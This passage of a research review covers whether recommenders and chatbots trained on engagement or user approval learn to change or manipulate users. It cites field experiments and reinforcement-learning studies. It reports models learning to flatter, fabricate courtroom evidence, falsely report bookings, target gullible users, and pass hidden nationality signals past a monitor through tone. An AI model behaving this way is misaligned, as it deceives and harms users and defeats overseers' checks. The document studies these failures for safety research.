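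In the worked example, a system with a discount factor of 0.95 shows the user five unfavoured items only because they change her. It would drop them if her tastes were fixed, so it fails the test. Now suppose a second system shows her favoured items from the start, and she grows keener on them as a result. Her tastes have changed here too, but the system would have shown her the same items if her tastes had been fixed. It passes because the influence is a side effect.

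This gives "deliberate" influence a workable meaning without any claim about what a machine intends. It is hard to apply because it requires retraining the system in a world where recommendations don't affect preferences. An engineer can remove that effect in a simulator but not in a live audience. Two training runs can also differ by chance, so one mismatched recommendation would be weak evidence.

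Better simulators could make the test more practical. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains recommendation policies on a model of user behaviour and compares their total reward over ten rounds. When the researchers edited a user's history, for instance by changing five-star ratings to one-star ratings, the simulated engagement changed accordingly. Engineers could train one policy on this kind of simulated user and another on a copy with frozen preferences, then compare the two policies. However, a policy could also learn to tamper with users in the simulator before it is deployed to real people.

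The test doesn't measure harm. A language-learning app would fail it for setting dull vocabulary drills in the first month so that its users will enjoy novels in the sixth. A video site would pass even if it damaged people's sleep, provided it did so only by giving them what they already like.

### Why a short horizon is not enough

An obvious remedy is to make the system myopic. With a discount factor of 0, the recommender in the worked example would never give up 1.5 clicks for a later gain. This removes the incentive to change users slowly for later engagement, provided that no other part of the training process rewards longer-term results.

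Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed how that condition can fail. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. The change can be in who the users are or in what they like. For example, if a news site's inflammatory articles drive moderate readers away, the remaining readers may be easier to predict, and the site's recommender will seem more accurate. The paper calls an incentive for such a shift "hidden" if a learner behaves as though it were absent, and "revealed" if the learner can learn to respond to it.

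The researchers tested this with a small game in which an agent plays against its own past self. Cooperating costs the agent 0.5 points now and adds 1 point in the next round. A learner that counts only the current round should never cooperate, and ordinary learners of this kind almost never did. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, with slightly altered settings. Learners that had happened to cooperate entered the next round with an advantage, so they scored well and the loop copied them. Cooperation often became common, although each learner was still training only on its immediate reward. The effect was stronger with large populations and more frequent selection.

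One myopic algorithm, Q-learning with a discount factor of 0, failed without any outer loop. It kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The agent mostly repeated its last choice, so it usually cooperated just after cooperating, when rewards were high, and defected just after defecting, when they were low. It wrongly credited the high rewards to its current choice rather than its previous one.

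Cooperation is harmless in this game, but like tampering, it means taking a small loss now for a better situation later. Product tests could also act as an outer loop. If a company tries several myopic recommenders and keeps the one with the best 30-day retention, it selects for long-run effects that it never trained them to produce. Choosing among a few versions applies far less selection pressure than an automated loop does, so this might matter only after many rounds of testing. Feedback can also produce lasting shifts that nobody sought. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, for example, Luo (2026) found that a sleep-reminder campaign on a short-video platform raised late-night use by 14.75%.

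A myopic system can also still learn influence that raises engagement immediately. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a myopic recommender chooses clickbait because it gets the most clicks now, although users become disillusioned and click less later. A system with a longer horizon would account for that loss and avoid the clickbait, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A longer horizon therefore encourages some kinds of influence and discourages others, and no single horizon prevents them all.

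Chatbots raise the same difficulty. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training language models to serve users' well-being, notes that raters usually compare replies within a single session. Replies that agree with or validate the user do well in such comparisons even when they work against the user's longer-term interests. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) adds that existing reinforcement learning for language models considers only immediate preferences and does not penalize a gradual deterioration in those preferences.

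Lengthening the training conversation does not remove these immediate flaws. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model held conversations of up to four replies with a simulated patient, and a second model scored each reply. The language model exploited the scorer in some of the same ways as when it trained on single replies, such as by stacking several questions. Four replies are far too few to reveal a strategy that takes weeks, so the experiment provides little evidence about user tampering.

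### Cutting the link between influence and reward

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. It moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so a learner that gives up clicks now to change one set of users is no longer with them when the extra clicks come. In the worked example, one system would show the five unfavoured items and other systems would get the extra clicks.

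In the small game, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary myopic learners. But with small populations and very frequent selection, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in a simulated news service, where users grew more interested in any topic the system showed them and more loyal when they liked what they saw. Population-based training had made that recommender more accurate, but had also made users' interests change faster and further. This happened only among recommenders already more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker ones could not take advantage of the incentive.

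Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) reran the news simulation in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. Their explanation is that the copies of the environment drift apart once training starts, so after many steps a learner no longer moves between equivalent situations. Swapping slowed learning at first, and users' preferences changed less. Later it made the recommendations more accurate, and preferences ended up changing more.

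One proposal is to give the system credit for its actions' effects on reward, except for effects that pass through a "delicate" part of the world. A part is delicate if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating it, as with a person's political beliefs. In practice, designers estimate how the user's preferences would have developed under some default policy, and score recommendations against those preferences instead of the ones the system has produced.

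In the worked example, this scoring would keep the user's click probability for favoured items at 0.4 whatever the system showed her. Showing the five unfavoured items would still lose the system 1.5 clicks, with no later gain, so tampering would not raise its score at any discount factor.

The paper illustrates the idea with an agent that must reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short path, and the agent could push them into the river. Under a path-specific objective, the agent takes the long way round. If the person has fallen into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, because it is free to respond to the situation as long as it doesn't create it for its own benefit. A recommender with this objective could likewise adapt to changes in a user's interests, including changes the recommender had caused by accident.

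In the news simulation, all three versions of the method slowed the change in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and each added less than 15% to the training time. Preferences still drifted, even when the system made recommendations at random, because these simulated users always became more interested in whatever they saw. An accurate recommender showed them the same topics more often, so their preferences changed faster, whether or not the recommender had an incentive to change them.

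Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive is enough only if the delicate part of the world is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do much damage. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people already encounter many attempts to change them. But they add that this would fail if the content a user finds most interesting happened to be the content that radicalizes them, because the system would then radicalize them even with no incentive to do so.

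The method also needs a great deal of information. Over more than one step, designers cannot tell from experiments alone how much of an effect passed through the user's preferences, so they need a simulator or strong assumptions. They also have to choose the default policy, which amounts to deciding how the user would have changed without the system.

### Learning from approval instead of outcomes

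*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", presents a Google DeepMind method that combines myopic training with a far-sighted overseer. After each action, the system receives its immediate reward plus the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. It never learns from what actually happens later. It can still pursue long-term plans, but only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer.

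For a recommender, the overseer might judge whether an item would be good for the user in the long run. Five articles she dislikes would get low ratings unless the overseer saw a benefit in them, so training would not reward the system for showing them. The overseer wouldn't need to know that opposing content can polarize people.

The researchers tested MONA on language models in a simulated loan office. A model rewrote each application to remove the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality, but the researchers had designed the task so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to pass the information to itself through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for some nationalities than for others, but with MONA it did not.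 Each step looked innocent alone, as each step of user tampering would. The experiment had only two steps and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model now well out of date.

The overseer's judgement has to stay independent of results. When the researchers based approval on what happened after a frozen copy of the model completed the task, the hidden signal came back. A company that built its "approval" score from predicted retention could have a similar problem, because items that made users more dependent would look like good long-term choices.

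*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested MONA with an imperfect overseer. In the Camera Dropbox toy task, an agent should push one box into a hole under a camera, but it can cheat by blocking the camera and pushing in two. In the original data, agents cheated 91.5% of the time under ordinary reinforcement learning and never under MONA with an ideal overseer. Heath replaced the ideal overseer with one that had learned from examples. The best agent never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the ideal overseer. The absence of cheating is not strong evidence of safety, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat. This was also a small pilot, with at most 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original. Heath sees content recommendation as a natural use for MONA, where the main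 difficulty would be building an approval score that reflects real value to the user.

Even with a good overseer, MONA does nothing to stop a single reply from winning reward by flattering the user, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. They also expect it to reduce performance, because it rules out good strategies that the overseer can't understand. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

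A rival approach delays the judgement. *RLHS* (2025) trains language models on ratings that people or simulated users give after seeing a simulation of how the advice turned out. In three simulated consulting tasks and in experiments with people, this served users better than training on immediate ratings, and satisfaction stayed high. The MONA researchers object that feedback based on outcomes is what lets a system learn multi-step tricks.

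Hindsight is probably most reliable when the user can check the outcome, such as whether a product had the features she needed. It is less reliable when the system has changed the standards she judges by. Carroll and colleagues show that if a system optimizes for the user's final verdict, influencing that verdict can be the best policy even over a single step. In the worked example, the user clicks more and likes what she sees after the five unfavoured items, and her rating in hindsight would probably be higher than the one she would have given at the start.

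## Have recommender systems been shown to change people in lasting ways?

Simulated users change in whatever way the programmer specifies, so only experiments on real users can show whether recommender systems change people. The clearest evidence on political opinion comes from X, formerly Twitter. In 2023, X users could choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed, which ranked posts and added some from other accounts. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used this setting to run an experiment without the company's involvement, which they report in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). They randomly assigned active US users to one feed or the other, paid them a few dollars to stay on it for about seven weeks, and then surveyed 4,965 of them.

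Before the experiment, 3,759 of these people (76%) used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 1,206 (24%) had chosen the chronological one. Within each group, the researchers compared those who switched to the other feed with those who stayed on the same one.

| Effect, in standard deviations | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
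| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| All policy and news opinions combined | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. About 25% of the people who switched the algorithm on called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with about 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Neither switch detectably changed which party people identified with or their affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

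Sample size probably doesn't explain the difference between switching on and switching off. If switching off had fully reversed the effect, the combined index of opinions would have fallen by about 0.12. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the 95% confidence interval for switching off runs from about −0.03 to +0.06, so a full reversal is very unlikely in that group.

### The accounts people kept following

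Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people followed. They used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts that some participants would see on each feed. The algorithmic feed had fewer posts from news organizations than the chronological one (11% versus 27%), more from political activists (27% versus 21%), and slightly more conservative posts (17% versus 15%). People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists. Those who switched it off followed much the same accounts as those who left it on.

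People keep seeing posts from the accounts they follow after they stop using the algorithm. After the seven weeks, the researchers looked at what participants would see on a chronological feed. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched the algorithm on than for people who had never switched. The estimate is imprecise, with a range of about 3 to 16 points, because few participants ran the extension. It is still the study's most direct evidence that the algorithm's influence could outlast its use.

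Some of this lasting change is in the user's account rather than in the user. A user who lost interest in an activist would still see the activist's posts until she unfollowed him. Clearing her list of followed accounts might therefore undo part of the effect, but it would not reverse a change in her opinions.

The experiment did not test whether the new opinions last. Participants answered the final survey while still on their assigned feeds, and nobody switched the algorithm on and then off again. The design therefore can't support a Nature Asia press summary that describes the effects as enduring after algorithmic curation ends. The people who switched the algorithm on had also previously opted out of X's default, unlike those who switched it off. The results held when the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits, but an unmeasured trait, such as a wish for control,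 could affect both the choice of feed and the response to a new one.

### Why removing an algorithm can show no effect

An earlier experiment, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from algorithmic to chronological feeds around the 2020 US election. The users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. After three months, the researchers found no significant change in polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

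Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested a narrower change on 23,377 Facebook users over the same period. They lowered the ranking of posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. Such posts fell to about 36% of what these users saw, compared with 54% in the control group. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

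These trials measured what happens when adults who have used Facebook for years see a different feed for three months, but not what those years of use had already done. Suppose an algorithm once moved its users' opinions by 0.2 standard deviations, and the change fades by 2% a week after the algorithm is removed. Twelve weeks later, people taken off the algorithm would differ from those still on it by only about 0.04 standard deviations, too little for Nyhan and colleagues to detect. If the change faded by 10% a week, the difference would be about 0.14, and they probably would detect it. A null result after removal is therefore much better evidence against effects that fade quickly than against effects that last.

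Two other problems can hide an effect. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, a 2025 paper on experiments of this kind, points out that a chronological feed still contains posts that other people found through the algorithm and then shared. The experiments therefore compare more algorithmic influence with less, rather than with none. Users' interest in a type of content can also persist when they are shown less of it. Nyhan and colleagues found that users engaged with a larger share of the like-minded posts that they still saw. In the experiment reported in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), users who were shown fewer toxic posts shared fewer of them in total but a higher proportion of the ones they viewed.

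Studies in which people leave a platform offer some support for the idea that followed accounts matter. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarized. Deactivation cuts off followed accounts as well as the algorithm, but it also removes friends' posts, group discussions and a lot of screen time, so followed accounts are only one possible reason for the drop in polarization.

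An effect that was already in place before a trial began can't explain every null result, though. On X, affective polarization stayed the same even when people switched the algorithm on, so there is no need to suppose that Meta's trials, which switched it off, missed a lasting effect on that measure. This explanation is more useful for opinions about policies and current events, which did change when the algorithm was switched on.

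Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, partly for ethical reasons, since earlier research had linked such content to polarized attitudes. The precaution is reasonable, but it leads researchers towards the design that is worst at detecting entrenched effects.

### Twenty-three minutes of slanted videos

The main YouTube experiments increased exposure instead. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four of them, with nearly 9,000 participants. The researchers built a site that resembled YouTube and filled it with real videos and recommendations. *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), a preprint covering three of the experiments, describes the procedure. Each participant started with one video about gun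 control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next, for up to five videos in all. Some participants got balanced recommendations, and others got slanted ones that mostly matched the politics of the video they had just watched.

The slanted recommendations changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but had little effect on their opinions. Because participants could choose their own videos, the experiment captured some of the ways recommendations and taste affect each other, which forced viewing would miss. The results are good evidence against the idea that one session of slanted recommendations radicalizes a typical viewer.

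The University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube* provides much less evidence about gradual change than about short-term effects. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes before the survey, under a fifth of the two hours or more the average social media user spends on these platforms daily. The preprint explicitly leaves open whether long-term exposure could radicalize people, or whether exposure could radicalize those who are especially susceptible.

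A short trial can still find an effect if it changes the right posts. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reranked the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. Targeting posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party changed affective polarization. Switching a whole feed to chronological order changes many things at once, and some of them may cancel out. In the Meta trial, for example, Facebook users saw fewer uncivil posts but more untrustworthy ones.

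Companies' own experiments suggest that even a few months can be too short to measure the full effect of a change. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a collection of lessons from industry, describes a test in which the music service Pandora changed how many adverts listeners heard. The effects after a year could be more than double those after two months. In another test, YouTube made its home-page recommendations more varied, and the number of people who watched at least one video a day kept rising over more than four months. These results concern use rather than beliefs, but they give a reason to doubt that a trial lasting weeks captures the full effect of a feed. Some companies withhold a feature from randomly chosen groups, called holdouts, for much longer.

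### Habits that outlast a payment

Using social media can change how much people use it later. For *Digital Addiction*, a 2021 working paper revised in 2022, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones. An app recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from this time.

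While the payments lasted, people in this group used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a reduction of 39%. They still used them for 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. These later reductions are evidence of habit formation, in which using something now increases demand for it later. The fall from 19 minutes to 12 implies that the effect halves about every four or five weeks. This is a rough estimate from two averages, but it suggests that the habit lasts for months and eventually fades.

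Participants predicted quite accurately how the payments would affect their use afterwards. But when they learned about the payments three weeks in advance, they barely cut back before the payments began, although someone who fully accounted for the habit would have. They seemed to know about the habit without acting on that knowledge. A user like this could accurately describe how an app affects her and still be affected by it.

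A habit isn't necessarily harmful, so the researchers also measured self-control problems, meaning using the apps more than one would have chosen in advance. They gave a separate random group an optional tool for setting daily time limits that were hard to override. Nobody paid this group to use the tool, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept those limits until the end of the study. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day. Using an economic model that combines the two experiments, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day.

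That figure depends on the model's assumptions, including how quickly habits decay. The participants were also volunteers, studied in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. In a later policy brief with the same title, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) note that short-form video has grown dramatically since then. They also report that the estimated effect of self-control problems rises when they adjust the sample to resemble the US population.

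The payment experiment is better evidence than the X study that something in the person can change for months, because the researchers measured behaviour after the payments ended. But it doesn't isolate the effect of recommendation. The payments changed how much people used their phones while the feeds kept working as usual, and web browsers have no central feed. Some of the habit may come from messages, boredom or having a phone within reach. The recommenders may also have adapted to users who were suddenly less active.

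### A reminder to go to bed

The sleep-reminder campaign in Luo's 2026 paper ran for a week in spring 2022 on one of China's largest short-video platforms. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a random 10% of users, the platform ranked these videos slightly higher between 1 and 5 a.m. The boost stopped once a user had been shown one reminder, so it changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos an average user receives each day.

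The analysis covers 100,000 users who were eligible for the boost and 100,000 who were not. About 18% of eligible users saw a reminder, compared with 2% of ineligible users. The 14.75% rise in late-night use during the campaign is an average over all eligible users, including those who saw no reminder.

The effect continued after the boost ended. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign. Total use stayed a little under 1% higher for six weeks, after which the difference was no longer statistically detectable.

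Luo's explanation is that the reminders accidentally gave the recommender new information about users' tastes. Before the campaign, it had shown some people few celebrity videos, so it had little evidence that they liked them. When these people watched the reminder, the system updated its estimate of their tastes and began recommending different videos. As this explanation predicts, the recommendations moved towards topics popular with fans of celebrity content. Viewing of live streams, which the feed's ranking did not control, was unaffected. On this account, the campaign had a lasting effect on the system's estimate of users' tastes but did not change the tastes themselves.

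This is plausible, but some of the results don't fit it well. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games' share of recommendations rose by almost 4%, while celebrity entertainment's rose by only 0.6%. If the whole rise in late-night use came from people who saw a reminder because of the boost, their late-night use must have nearly doubled during the campaign, which would be a remarkable effect for one short video.

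Luo also had no separate measure of taste. Someone who stays up watching better-matched videos for a few weeks may form a habit of staying up, and Allcott and colleagues' results suggest this could easily happen. Luo argues that habit would repeat old viewing patterns rather than reshape the feed across dozens of topics. That is a good argument against habit as the only cause, but habit and a change in taste could both have contributed. To separate them, the platform would have had to give both groups the same feed after the campaign and see whether their behaviour still differed.

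### Side effect or strategy?

A lasting change in users does not by itself prove user tampering, since it could also be a side effect of recommending whatever people are likely to engage with now.

The X results could have occurred with or without tampering. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged about 13,200 likes, compared with 2,800 in the chronological feed, so the algorithm clearly favoured popular posts. If conservative activists wrote many of the posts that people engaged with, a system that did not optimise for later clicks could have promoted those posts, and users might then have followed the activists. The company's owner could also have preferred such posts. The experiment did not include the counterfactual test that Kasirzadeh and Evans proposed, so it cannot settle whether tampering was involved.

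None of the other experiments answers that question. In the Meta and YouTube studies, researchers designed the alternative feeds themselves, so the results show how people respond to those feeds rather than why a company's system recommends what it does. Allcott and colleagues changed users' incentives but not the recommenders. Luo's formal model assumes that a user's taste is a fixed number the platform tries to estimate, which rules out tampering.

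In March 2026, the decision in *K.G.M. v. Meta* held Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms, as Allcott and colleagues note in their policy brief. That finding is about what people at the companies chose to build, not whether an algorithm learned to change users. An algorithm could learn to do that without anyone choosing it, and a company could deliberately build an addictive feature that involves no learning, such as endless scrolling.

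No published field study appears to have tested whether a live recommender changes its users in order to raise their later engagement. A platform could start by randomly assigning some users to a recommender trained only on immediate clicks and others to one trained on return visits over several months. It could then show both groups the same feed and compare their tastes. If the second group's tastes had changed more, and in ways that made people return more often, that would be evidence that the longer horizon caused the extra change. The platform would still need the counterfactual test to show that the change was more than a side effect.

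## What do chatbots learn when they are trained on user approval or attention?

The experiments on recommender systems measure users and mostly don't examine the system itself. With chatbots, researchers can also study the system by rewarding a model for approval or attention and then reading what it writes.

### From a heart emoji to a reward

Training needs a score for every reply, but users seldom give one. On Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot, people put a heart reaction on about one message in a thousand. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta's researchers dealt with this. They used a million of the chatbot's replies, some with hearts and some without, to train a reward model, a second model that estimates how likely a reply is to get a heart. The chatbot then wrote several replies to each training prompt, and the researchers trained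 it towards those with the best combined scores for predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety.

A heart rates a single reply, but the researchers chose it partly because it correlates with whether users keep coming back. Users who gave hearts to a 10-percentage-point larger share of replies on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But training for hearts might not bring anyone back, because people who already like a chatbot probably both give more hearts and return more often.

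In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts got 28% more hearts (about 128 per 100,000 messages instead of 100), but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. A version with less weight on hearts got 9.7% more, and its helpfulness score fell by 4%. The replies became more cheerful, and the gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

Users often put a heart on a friendly farewell, so the model also learned to say goodbye when nobody was leaving. In some cases it did this at every turn with a user who was typing gibberish. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the model asked about half as many follow-up questions. Rewarding approval of each reply had taught it to end conversations, which rewarding time spent would have discouraged.

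Chai Research's reward model predicted slightly further ahead, covering whether the user would keep talking as well as whether they would accept the reply. When Irvine and colleagues tried the two targets separately, predicting only continuation made conversations 24% longer and raised 30-day retention by 12%, while predicting only acceptance made conversations just 4% longer but raised retention by 25%. The replies that most prolong a conversation are therefore not necessarily the ones that most improve retention.

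### Learning which users to manipulate

Average results can hide what happens to particular people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small and now well out-of-date chatbot that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the chatbot, and some of these simulated users rewarded harmful replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot towards its best-rated conversations and away from its worst-rated ones.

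They built four settings. In the first, users described a problem such as drug use or anger and wanted support for acting on it. In the second, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed and only the chatbot could see the error. In the third, users were unsure whether to do something risky, and later rated the chatbot more highly if they had gone ahead and enjoyed it. In the fourth, users asked political questions that revealed their own views.

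When every simulated user was "gameable", meaning that harmful influence could win a good rating, the chatbot learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds in all four settings. For example, it falsely reported successful bookings and encouraged a transplant patient to skip a dose of the medicine that prevents organ rejection.

Assuming that everyone would reward such replies is unrealistic, so the researchers reran the first setting with only 2% of users gameable. The chatbot could see a short memory note about each user, with clues to their character. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the gameable users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In one comparison, a user named Mateo confessed to shouting at his kitchen staff and his wife. When the note suggested he was independent, the chatbot praised his honesty and offered to help him find the causes of his anger. When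 the note suggested he was gullible, the chatbot blamed his staff and family and told him to assert his dominance.

A simple calculation shows why 2% of users can be enough. Suppose a manipulative reply raises a gameable user's rating by 0.5 and lowers anyone else's by 0.5. If the chatbot used it on everybody, the average rating would fall by 0.48. If it used the reply only on the gameable 2%, the average would rise by 0.01. The gain is tiny, but nothing in the reward offsets it. It disappears if the chatbot mistakes more than about 2% of ordinary users for gameable ones, so it depends heavily on how easy gameable users are to recognize. In follow-up tests where half the users were gameable, the chatbot could learn to target them based on arbitrary traits, small differences in the first message, or an earlier exchange in the same conversation, though it was somewhat less accurate in some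 of these cases.

The researchers tested two safeguards, with mixed results. Adding standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them. When one user worried that subtitles might be tiring, the chatbot said that they could be, and that it might be better to try a shorter film before buying a festival pass. A reviewer who saw only that reply might well think it was considerate.

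Standard tests also missed the problem. On one benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, the model that targeted 2% of users scored 0.13, compared with 0.14 before training. A model trained with the extra safety examples scored a seemingly better 0.06 but still behaved harmfully in the setting it was trained on. Benchmarks contain few of the cues that trigger the targeted behaviour, so a low score is weak evidence of how the model treats the people it has learned to recognize.

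As in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the researchers built the weakness into the users. The experiment shows that a model will learn through ordinary training to target a small group of exploitable users if it can recognize them, but it doesn't measure how many real people would reward manipulative replies. It also provides little evidence about whether models learn to pursue delayed rewards, because the manipulative replies mostly earned their ratings within a step or two.

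### Customers, voters and jurors

Training on an audience's choices can have a similar effect even when nobody designs the audience to be gullible. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 people with different personalities, who explained their reactions and chose the message they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning message and, in one version, on the audience's explanations too.

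The table gives results for that version. The win rate is how often the simulated audience preferred the trained model's message to one from the same model before training, so 50% would mean no improvement. The last two columns give the share of messages that GPT-4o judged to contain the named problem.

| Task and model | Win rate | Problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
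| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The models had instructions to stay truthful, yet the problem became more common in five of the six rows. The largest gain in popularity came with nearly three times as much disinformation, but most of the other increases in the problem were only about a percentage point. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. The paper's abstract makes the pattern look neater than it is, because it pairs a 6.3% sales gain from one training method with a 14% rise in misrepresentation from the other.

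El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's sales pitches to real people, who chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). At least for this task, the gain in appeal carried over from simulated customers to real people. Each audience saw a message only once, so a false claim about a product could never lose the seller a later sale.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for changing a belief over three messages. A small model acted as prosecutor in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and a larger one acted as a juror. The reward was essentially the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify claims the prosecutor had made up.

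The untrained Qwen3-8B raised a stubborn juror's probability, which began at 10%, by an average of 37 percentage points. After training, the average increase was 86 points, but fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The models fabricated less often against a juror who began at 50%, which suggests that resistance made dishonest tactics more rewarding. The fabrication also carried over to tasks outside the training, such as persuading someone to view a house.

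Logical argument, an honest tactic, was also among the methods associated with larger changes in belief, but it earned no extra reward. Not all the fabrication was deliberate. As training went on, the models became worse at recognizing their own false claims, even outside the courtroom role. When trained to detect fabrications, they learned to do so almost perfectly, but they still used dishonest and coercive tactics almost as often.

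Penalizing those tactics directly was more effective and cut their number by more than half, but persuasiveness then rose by only about 27%, far less than without the penalty. The best compromise also started the models on honest examples written by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini. Even these results may somewhat overstate the improvement, because one model identified forbidden tactics both during training and in the final evaluation, so a prosecutor could have learned tactics that this model tends to miss.

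The trial ends with a belief about a verdict, so it is more like a scammer's final request than a companion chatbot's daily conversation. A companion chatbot that depended on return visits would have to keep dealing with the person it had lied to.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that reached millions of users in April 2025. The update gave users' approval more weight in training by adding a reward based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

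OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment. Because several things changed at once, the episode doesn't show how much the ratings alone contributed. The effect was in the same direction as in Meta's experiment, where giving more weight to user approval left less for everything else.

Before release, automated evaluations of the model's behaviour were generally positive. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small sample of users and compares the results, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about its tone and style, and OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the model.

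The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. In a statement that month, reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o / OpenAI News 2025* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. It later promised to test for sycophancy before releases and let concerns about personality or reliability block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

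In May 2025, OpenAI also gave examples of what it was rewarding: whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its published rules for model behaviour, and liked by users. Time spent and return visits are not among these examples, but its A/B tests measure "usage patterns", so heavier use could still count in a version's favour.

### When the user says goodbye

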